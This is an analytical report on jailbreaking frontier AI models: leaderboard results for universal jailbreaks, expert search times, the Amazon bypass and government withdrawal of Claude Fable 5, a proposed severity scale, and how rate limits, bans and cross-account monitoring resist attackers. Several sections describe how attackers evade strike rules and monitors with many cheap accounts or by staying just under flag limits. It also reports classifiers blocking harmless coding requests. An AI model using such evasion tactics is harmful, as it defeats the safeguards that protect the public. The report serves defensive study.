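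The test covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber domains. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight harmful requests per domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tested on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in any one domain.

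| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. An expert would therefore need only one or two tries to find one against either model.

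The dollar figures are good for ranking the models but are poor estimates of what an attacker would pay. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they depend heavily on the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the project's announcement, puts the cost of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24, which is the total spent on the tests divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An appendix to the report puts the cost of the same jailbreak at $206 by modeling an attacker who screens combinations one at a time, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first success.

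The announcement also says that an attack costing $58 worked in every domain. The report does not support this, because it requires success in only one domain, and no tested combination was a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

The significance of finding no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how the attacker searches. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none in 1,000 random combinations makes it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of combinations are universal jailbreaks, but 0.3% of 10^8 combinations is still 300,000. If only 100 worked, a random sample of 1,000 would have about one chance in 1,000 of including at least one. The 500 expert combinations add useful evidence, but the 3/*n* rule does not apply to them because they were not drawn at random.

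FAR.AI uses the 0.3% bound to conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. That figure is better read as an average for someone who searches at random. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, about one such attacker in ten would succeed by spending no more than a tenth of the average. A skilled attacker might need to spend much less, as the results for Grok and Gemini suggest.

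Grading errors could also hide some universal jailbreaks. People who checked a sample of 600 answers found that the automatic graders had missed 24% of the real successes. If the graders missed the same share everywhere, a method that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold. In biology, where the test found no universal jailbreaks on any of the four models, the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a method that worked every time would score only about 67%. The misses may be concentrated in borderline answers, which would make the effect smaller.

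Finally, the test left out adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the most robust systems, and describe their standard as a minimum for a secure model. That minimum is still informative, because two leading models failed it in July 2026 even though defences that other companies already used would have stopped many of the attacks.

### Hours of expert work

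The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks companies' models at their invitation and records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first, using a vulnerability that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. At an illustrative $200 an hour, the search cost rose from about $33 to $1,400. Despite this large improvement, an organised group could easily pay the higher figure if it could hire the right person. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

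The protection is also narrow. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a December talk by a member of AISI's team, describes a model that took the team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Across recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models were not much harder to attack. Among models in a public competition, scores on a benchmark of scientific ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies and AISI attribute the improvements mainly to deliberate work on safeguards, which companies have concentrated on a few subjects.

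Time is a rough measure, as Davies says, because it depends on who is searching and what they already know. AISI's team has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and its methods improve along with the defences. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools spread, experts will be able to search more extensively in each hour of work.

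Results from 2026 show how much the outcome depends on who is searching. In the summer, FAR.AI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. Earlier in the year, AISI's experts had needed only six hours to develop one for cyber misuse. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify the final version. The updates may explain the different results, but so may the search methods, since FAR.AI used a fixed set of known components and AISI's experts invented their own.

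OpenAI has since strengthened several layers. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that use the model's internal signals to detect cyber misuse, and used automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improve its defences against them. For GPT-6 Astra, it focused on the model's own refusals and on safeguards that can take several conversations into account. OpenAI reports that Astra also resists jailbreaks better during long tasks.

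GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of why a developer has to test the layers together as well as separately. The model's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests was only 59%, yet the complete service withstood FAR.AI's attacks. Because the two tests used different attacks, comparing them can't establish how much the classifiers contributed, but a model with mediocre refusals can evidently be part of a system that withstands many known attacks.

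## What a single bypass is worth, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Somebody will probably get past even a well-tested system eventually. The damage depends on what the attacker can do with one success. A single answer may be all they need, one of fifty they need, or something a free tool would have given them anyway.

### One answer or many

Some cyberattacks fit the one-success premise well. If a jailbroken model finds a serious, previously unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of computers, the attacker has something valuable even if the model refuses every later request. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, one such output can raise a jailbreak's rating by itself, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable.

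A weapons project usually needs much more. The attacker has to complete many steps over weeks or months, and new questions come up whenever something goes wrong. If the project needs *m* answers and the attacker gets each one independently with probability *q*, the chance of getting them all is *q*^*m*.

| Chance of getting each answer (*q*) | 5 answers | 20 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
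| 50% | 3% | 1 in a million | under 1 in a trillion |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% | 1 in 70,000 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Here *q* is the chance of getting an answer to a question in all the attempts the attacker makes at it, so unlimited attempts remove most of the protection. When *p* is 1%, an attacker who can recognise each success and move on to the next question needs an average of 2,000 attempts to get 20 answers. That is 20 times the work of getting one answer, which is inconvenient but a much smaller obstacle than one-in-a-million odds.

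A universal jailbreak removes the protection in another way, because the successes are no longer independent. Suppose an attacker without one has a 30% chance of getting each of 20 answers. The chance of getting all 20 is about one in 29 billion. Now suppose the attacker also has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak that works on 95% of requests. The chance of getting all 20 answers rises to about one in 280, which is about 100 million times higher. The average chance of getting any one answer rises only from 30% to 31%, so a developer who tracked only that average would miss the change.

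When a project takes weeks, the developer also has time to fix the bypass. If the chance of a fix is 20% each week, a bypass has only an 11% chance of lasting ten weeks. Asking everything on the first day may not be enough, because an attacker can't know in advance which steps will go wrong.

### When the answers are wrong

Some bypasses make the model worse at the task, so the answer an attacker gets may not be correct. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell under two bypasses. The fall understates the loss of ability, because the test is multiple choice with four options and random guessing would score 25%. If we assume the model either knows an answer or guesses at random, we can estimate how much it still knew.

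| Condition | Accuracy | Estimated share of answers known | Chance that ten answers are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 74.2% | 66% | 5% |
| Milder bypass | 49% | 32% | 0.08% |
| Harsher bypass | 32.3% | 10% | 0.001% |

By this estimate, the milder bypass destroyed about half of the model's usable knowledge and the harsher one about 85%. The last column uses the raw accuracies and assumes errors are independent.

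How much this hurts the attacker depends on whether they can spot a wrong answer. Suppose a project has ten steps and each answer is right 49% of the time. An expert who can check each answer, and ask again when it's wrong, needs about 20 answers on average. A novice who discovers a mistake only when the whole project fails needs about 1,250 complete attempts. The expert's task is like guessing a password one letter at a time and being told when each letter is correct, rather than having to guess the whole password at once.

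A novice can recover some of the loss by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. If the model's errors were random, with 49% of answers right and the rest spread evenly over the three wrong options, the most common answer after 50 repetitions would almost always be right. But a model that lacks a piece of knowledge tends to repeat the same wrong answer, so repetition helps less with those errors than with random ones.

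The measurements cover one model from 2025, one test and two bypasses. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as consistent with studies by Souly and colleagues (2024) and Nikolić and colleagues (2025). But there is no obvious reason for a bypass to reduce accuracy if it lets the model reason and write normally, so a developer shouldn't count on a loss of accuracy when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

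Neither discount helps much against skilled cyberattackers, who may need only one good result and can often check it by running the code. The most prominent dispute so far over the value of a bypass was about cyberattacks.

### Three weeks in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked many requests about cybersecurity, which the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

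People almost immediately claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one such claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots as evidence. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also pointed out that bypassing a model's refusals does not switch off the separate classifiers.

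A report from researchers at Amazon had far greater consequences. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then met White House officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. The officials decided to restrict access, and President Trump approved the decision. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

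On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the government had never before used this power to restrict an AI model.

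On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added a new classifier. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after it was withdrawn. The public had been able to use it for three days before the withdrawal.

### How much the bypass gave away

The administration feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and use the model for attacks. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner".

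Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but disputed its value. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the shutdown, the company called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern. After more than two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration.

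Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and largely agreed with Anthropic. In her description of the experiment, quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and they needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into working test scripts. Moussouris found the bypass easy to carry out but thought that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Anthropic had asked her to review the report (Fortune, 2026), so her assessment was not wholly independent.

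According to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the bypass was worrying because it let Fable 5 write proofs of concept, which are short programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams routinely use them to understand flaws and check repairs, but an attacker can use one as a starting point for an attack.

Anthropic's comparison is strong evidence that the results in the Amazon report added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have produced. Researchers test on known and planted flaws because they can check the answers, but such flaws are also the ones that weaker models are most likely to find. Learning whether the bypass unlocked the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart would require trying it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic states that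 the bypass exposed no such abilities, but it doesn't describe a test of this kind.

People already knew that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. According to CNAS, Anthropic wrote in the model card for Fable 5 that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently did not count this as a universal jailbreak, because it said on 12 June that no tester had found one. It had also warned at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. The officials' reasoning about foreign adversaries was therefore sound, but it would have applied equally on the day of release and to every competing model.

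Anthropic's main objection was that no company could release a frontier model if one narrow bypass were enough to withdraw it. A rule that allows no bypasses requires *p* to be zero for every input, which refusal training and classifiers cannot achieve. A workable rule has to set some limit on the harm that bypasses make possible.

The government had some reason to be nervous. Anthropic had argued that the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly, then offered the public a model with the same abilities behind safeguards. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. When only safeguards keep the public from using a dangerous ability, even a minor failure looks alarming to outsiders.

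The shutdown also hurt defenders, who use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. For that reason, Moussouris and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the Commerce secretary to lift the controls.

### A bypass into the safety margin

Part of the disagreement came from how Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine for professional testers but dangerous when attackers do them. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find, and benign uses include debugging and repairing known flaws.

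Anthropic wants to block the first two categories of requests. To miss fewer of them, it set Fable 5's classifiers to also block many low-risk and benign requests, which it calls the safety margin. A user who gets past the classifiers may therefore reach only material that Anthropic would allow if it could separate the categories perfectly. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June in this minor class.

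When a company blocks a wide margin of harmless requests, people will find more bypasses that produce only harmless answers, so the number of known bypasses is a poor measure of danger. But the margin also gives the company a convenient way to dismiss any embarrassing report, by saying that the bypass produced only harmless answers. An outsider can check that claim only by testing whether the same method also produces harmful ones.

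### A block rate of over 99%

Anthropic considered the bypass minor but trained a new classifier to stop it. The company reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. If each try had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At a block rate of 99.9%, which "over 99%" also covers, the chance would be 9.5%.

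However, the tries may not be independent. Anthropic gives its figure as a share of cases, and some cases may pass more easily than others. Suppose one wording in 20 gets through a fifth of the time and the others never do. The average pass rate is still 1%, but an attacker who uses one randomly chosen wording for all 100 tries has only about a 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who picks a new wording at random for each try still has a 63% chance.

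An attacker who learns from each refusal could do better than 63%. The reported rate applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker who knows that Anthropic has blocked it will look for a slightly different one. The pass rate for that variant might be 1% or 50%, and we can't work it out from the published figure. Anthropic also doesn't say how many tests the figure is based on, although about 300 consecutive blocks would be enough to support a 99% block rate with 95% confidence for the inputs tested.

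An attacker who gets past the classifier also needs the answer to be useful. If only one in ten of the answers that get through is useful, *p* is 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 9.5%. If none is useful, as Anthropic maintains, trying more often doesn't help the attacker.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities. An attacker blocked by the new classifier may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. This fallback makes sense if the aim is to protect only the abilities that set Fable 5 apart, but then the block rate is a poor measure of how much the fix reduced the danger from this technique.

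Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The failure of the old safeguards had led to the shutdown, but according to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

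### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. When it announced Fable 5's return, it proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It then published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
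|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct tasks or targets it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
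| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors cannot lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the total understates the danger, for example because no fix will be available soon or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

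The danger from a jailbreak depends on how likely people are to use it multiplied by how much harm each use does. Adding scores can reflect this because adding on a logarithmic scale is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If each point stands for a threefold increase in danger, four points stand for an 81-fold increase (3^4). A jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and a breadth of 0 then ranks equal to one with a gain of 3 and a breadth of 1, if their other scores match. That is reasonable for harms that take many steps, where breadth helps the attacker cover all of them. It makes less sense when one answer is enough, so the exception for a single severe output is needed.

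A jailbreak also scores lower for capability gain on the scale if it produces a mix of right and wrong answers that only an expert can tell apart, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

Anthropic shows how ratings change over time with a hypothetical model that someone jailbreaks into finding Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw. Every security scanner now detects it, so the same jailbreak would give an attacker no added capability and would rate CJS-0.

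Anthropic says the Amazon bypass also gave no capability gain, so on that account it would rate CJS-0 however easy it was to use. An official who believed the bypass gave attackers even a little extra help would have to add points for ease and discoverability, and might reach a much higher level. The scale would have narrowed the June dispute to which other models can do the same thing, a question both sides could test, but it would not have settled the dispute.

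### Objections to the scale

Comparing each jailbreak with other available tools makes sense for judging how much danger one company has added, but is less suitable for judging the total danger. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, two of Fable 5's rivals were jailbroken for under $300 each. If a cheaply jailbroken rival can perform the same attack, a new jailbreak of Fable 5 gets a low score even though the attack is just as harmful. Every company could point to the others to make its own jailbreaks look minor.

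The criterion for ease of weaponisation may also give too much credit for a low *p*. Retrying many times by hand is laborious, but a program can do it automatically. A technique that works once in 100 tries then takes almost no more human effort than one that works every time, provided the program can recognise a success and nobody stops it. The fuller draft puts more emphasis on human skill and effort, which partly answers this objection.

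The scale also gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or help experts. With biological weapons, a major worry is that a model could help novices do what only experts can do now, so the scale would need different definitions for that subject. Anthropic has proposed it only for cybersecurity, and the reporting programme it launched for Fable 5 has the same limit. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises that programme as unusually open, because anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and can tell other affected companies about it. But the programme pays nothing, and the article calls for a similar channel for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It suggests that cybersecurity got one first more because of outside pressure than because of the size of the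 risk.

CNAS proposed a different set of criteria four days before Anthropic's: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality matches Anthropic's breadth, unlocks roughly matches capability gain, and diffusion roughly matches discoverability. Depth, which has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale, measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that an agent carries out alone. For a project that needs many answers, depth could matter as much as breadth, because a method that fails after the first reply forces the attacker to start again each time.

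Experience in software security suggests that a severity score alone will not be enough to set priorities. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws. Teams now often combine CVSS with a separate estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw, since many high-scoring flaws never lead to an attack. The idea of a common scale has still spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a CVSS-style rating system in November 2026.

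Who assigns the scores also matters. The rule against lowering a level prevents a company from explaining away a high total, but not from giving a low score for capability gain at the start. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process that would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and judge its severity. The government could then choose a proportionate response, from a simple repair to a full withdrawal. CNAS lists restricting access to users with verified identities as an intermediate option. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality in June, it could have kept Fable 5 running for US citizens.

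## When rate limits, bans and monitoring restore the balance

Severity ratings and government reviews are used after someone has found a bypass. The company hosting a model can act earlier, while the attacker is still searching, because every attempt comes through an account that the company can slow down, inspect or close. How much this helps depends mainly on what a replacement account costs and how fast the company reacts.

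### Rate limits on their own

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time, but by itself it does little. In the earlier power-law example with α = 0.4, cutting the attempts at each request from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the attack success rate (ASR) only from about 96% to 89%. A limit that ordinary customers could tolerate therefore mainly helps against harmful requests that take the most attempts to succeed.

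The limit helps more when *p* is already very low. If a request's *p* is one in a million, the same cut from 10,000 attempts to 1,000 lowers the attacker's chance from 1% to 0.1%.

Attackers can also get around a limit by waiting or by opening more accounts. If each account is limited to 100 attempts a day, 10,000 attempts take 100 days on one account or one day on 100 accounts. The delay helps only if the company notices the attempts and responds during that time.

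### The cost of getting caught

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, draws a flag with probability *d*, and otherwise fails quietly. The company closes an account after *k* flags, and the attacker has *A* accounts. Quiet failures change nothing, so only the attempts that end in a success or a flag matter, and each of those is a flag with probability *d*/(*p* + *d*). The attacker loses only if all *kA* flags come before the first success. The chance of success is therefore

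1 − [*d*/(*p* + *d*)]^(*kA*).

When *p* is much smaller than *d*, this is close to 1 − e^(−*kAp*/*d*). With bans, the attacker's chance of success depends on the ratio of *p* to *d* and the number of flags the attacker can receive before being locked out, rather than on *p* and the number of attempts.

Suppose each attempt has a 0.0001 chance of success (*p*) and a 0.5 chance of being flagged (*d*), and the company bans an account after one flag. Each account then lasts about two attempts, and the attacker needs about 3,470 accounts for an even chance of success. At an assumed $20 each, the accounts cost roughly $69,000. The roughly 7,000 attempts would cost only $70 at one cent each, so the bans make the attack about a thousand times more expensive. If the company waits for five flags before banning an account, the attacker needs only about 690 accounts.

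| Chance of a flag per attempt (*d*) | Accounts for even odds, one strike | Cost at $20 each | Accounts for even odds, five strikes | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,470 | $69,000 | 690 | $14,000 |
| 5% | 350 | $6,900 | 70 | $1,400 |
| 0.5% | 35 | $700 | 7 | $140 |

Attackers therefore have a strong reason to look for attempts that fail without being detected. Lowering *d* from 50% to 0.5% helps them as much as raising *p* a hundredfold. A refusal that nobody records also goes undetected, so a developer should count the attempts its model refused as well as the ones its classifiers caught.

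The formula assumes that the company closes an account before the next attempt. Suppose instead that it reviews flags once a day and lets each account make 1,000 attempts a day. Each account can then make about 1,000 attempts before the company closes it, and seven accounts are enough for even odds of a success. Lower rate limits reduce the number of attempts an account can make before the ban, so the attacker needs about 70 accounts with a limit of 100 attempts a day and about 690 with a limit of ten.

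The formula also treats the accounts as unconnected. If the company can link them, so that one flag closes ten accounts, the attacker needs about 34,700 accounts instead of 3,470. An attacker who learns from each failure needs fewer accounts.

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the automated search the institute announced in February 2026 took about 660,000 queries and $330 on accounts exempt from bans. The institute urges developers to monitor patterns across their traffic. If half the queries in a search of that length were flagged, banning each account after one flag would close about 330,000 accounts.

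### What a new account costs

The $20 in these examples is a guess, and the true price could be far lower. A University of Cambridge index tracks what dealers charge to get a fake account through a text-message check. According to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), a throwaway number typically costs less than 30 cents, and Euronews (2025) reports prices as low as 8 cents. At 30 cents each, numbers for 3,470 accounts cost about $1,000, so the check adds almost nothing to the attacker's costs.

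The Star also notes that an account may still be closed after passing the check. If a company closes nine out of ten fake accounts before anyone can use them, each usable account costs ten times as much. Stricter identity rules also raise the price. The Cambridge researchers found that verification was almost as cheap for the United States and Britain as for Russia, but expensive for Japan and Australia because of SIM card prices and photo identification rules.

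*SoK* (2023) puts the price of a fake identity document at about $200 and a fake payment card at $25 to $300. If each of the 3,470 accounts needed its own document, the documents alone would cost about $690,000. But attackers often reuse identifiers across accounts. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older data on fake Google accounts, in which 58% of the abusive accounts shared a phone number with at least four others. If five accounts can share one $200 document, the cost falls to about $140,000. A company can limit how many accounts each document supports, or use the shared document to find all five accounts and close them together.

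Some organisations already run fake accounts on the necessary scale. The best evidence concerns distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. With a *d* of 0.5 and one strike, 20,000 accounts would give an attacker a 98% chance of success if *p* were 0.0001, and about a 4% chance if *p* were one in a million. A network that makes its money by selling access might not want to lose 20,000 accounts on one search, so an attack on this scale is possible but not necessarily likely.

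Bans disrupt such operations, but often only briefly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The company attributes one distillation campaign, which used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese firm Alibaba. When Anthropic banned the accounts, the campaign quickly moved to a second pool. Another operator ran a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. For operators like these, replacing banned accounts is a routine expense. A ban is probably a much bigger obstacle for someone working alone with one phone, one bank card and no supplier.

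### Strikes against innocent users

Banning people at their first flag would cost attackers the most, but would also drive away many customers. Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers refused 0.05% of traffic. If harmless queries are flagged independently at that rate, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 39% chance of at least one flag but only about a 0.02% chance of five. Allowing five strikes instead of one is therefore a very good trade for most subjects, because it cuts wrongful bans by a factor of about 2,300 and the attacker's costs by only a factor of five.

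Suppose a service has ten attackers and a million innocent users who each send 1,000 harmless queries. The one-strike rule would ban about 393,000 innocent users, too many for anyone to review by hand. The five-strike rule would ban about 170, who would still outnumber the attackers by 17 to one, but a small team could review all 180 accounts by hand before closing any of them.

Flags also have to expire, because someone who sends 10,000 harmless queries has a 56% chance of collecting at least five, and a lifetime count would eventually close the heaviest users' accounts. But if flags expire after a month, a patient attacker can stop at four on each account and wait. In the example with a *d* of 0.5, an attacker doing this with 100 accounts would reach even odds of success in about nine months without a ban. The company would have those nine months to notice that 100 accounts keep stopping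 just short of the limit.

Flags cluster on people whose legitimate work looks like misuse. Suppose 1% of users are biologists and security researchers who draw flags on 5% of their queries, and nobody else draws any. The average rate is still 0.05%, but each specialist can expect 50 flags in 1,000 queries. A five-strike rule would ban practically all of them, which is 1% of all users instead of the 0.02% expected if flags fell at random across users. A 20-strike rule would still ban practically all of them.

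Anthropic's reported account bans rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) to 1.45 million in the second half, and then to 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). These figures don't separate jailbreaks from other violations.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
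| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the last six months of this period, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Most likely, faster enforcement led to more innocent people being banned, although Anthropic may also have become more lenient on appeal. The 42,000 overturned bans are only 0.4% of the 11.4 million total, but that isn't the error rate, because many people who are unfairly banned never appeal. Anthropic also bans accounts opened in unsupported countries or in breach of its terms of service, so some of the banned accounts were probably never used for anything dangerous.

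### Identity checks and trusted access

A company can also respond to a suspicious pattern by checking the user's identity. When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, its systems can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. An innocent customer loses some time and privacy but keeps the account, while someone with thousands of fake accounts needs an identity document for each one or has to reuse documents, which reveals that the accounts are connected.

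Knowing a user's identity does not establish their intent. Anthropic's report describes two researchers who used Claude in work on venoms and toxins that could have led to medicines or weapons. Its biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic does not say that the researchers meant harm. It concludes that a classifier cannot reliably recognise intent in such technical work. It also concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, in which approved users get help that the general public doesn't.

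Trusted access also makes strike rules fairer for everyone else. If the specialists in the example above move to their own programme, the remaining harmless users draw no flags, so the company can set a much stricter rule for them. But the approval has to be hard to fake. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had strengthened verification for all three.

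### Patterns that no single account shows

Under a strike rule, an attacker who makes only two attempts per account accumulates very few strikes on each one. Traffic-wide monitoring is meant to examine these attempts together, which may make them conspicuous.

Researchers tried monitoring and bans on image classifiers before jailbreaks became a concern. An attacker can learn how to make a classifier mislabel a picture by sending it many slightly altered copies and watching how the label changes. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed looking for these near-duplicates. Their defence stores a numerical summary of every query from an account and measures the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours in that history. If the average is too small, the defence bans the account.

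An attacker's obvious response is to spread the queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore searched for similar queries across all users. At first it looked very strong, cutting the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023). That success did not last, and *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concluded that this kind of defense was still insecure.

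False positives are a problem here too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are harmless but nearly identical. Requiring closer similarity before raising an alarm flags fewer innocent users but lets more attacks through. The image research suggests that pattern detection works very well against attackers who don't account for it, and that developers should expect worse results against attackers who do.

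Language-model traffic offers richer patterns. Anthropic gives the example of an ordinary-looking request for data analysis, which is unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for such connections as requests come in. It works in four steps:

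- An ordinary monitor gives each exchange a score for suspiciousness.
- The system converts the exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds it to the group of past exchanges it most resembles, whichever accounts they came from.
- It waits until a group has collected enough moderately suspicious exchanges, or until a single exchange scores high.
- A language model then reads the related exchanges together and decides whether they belong to one harmful project.

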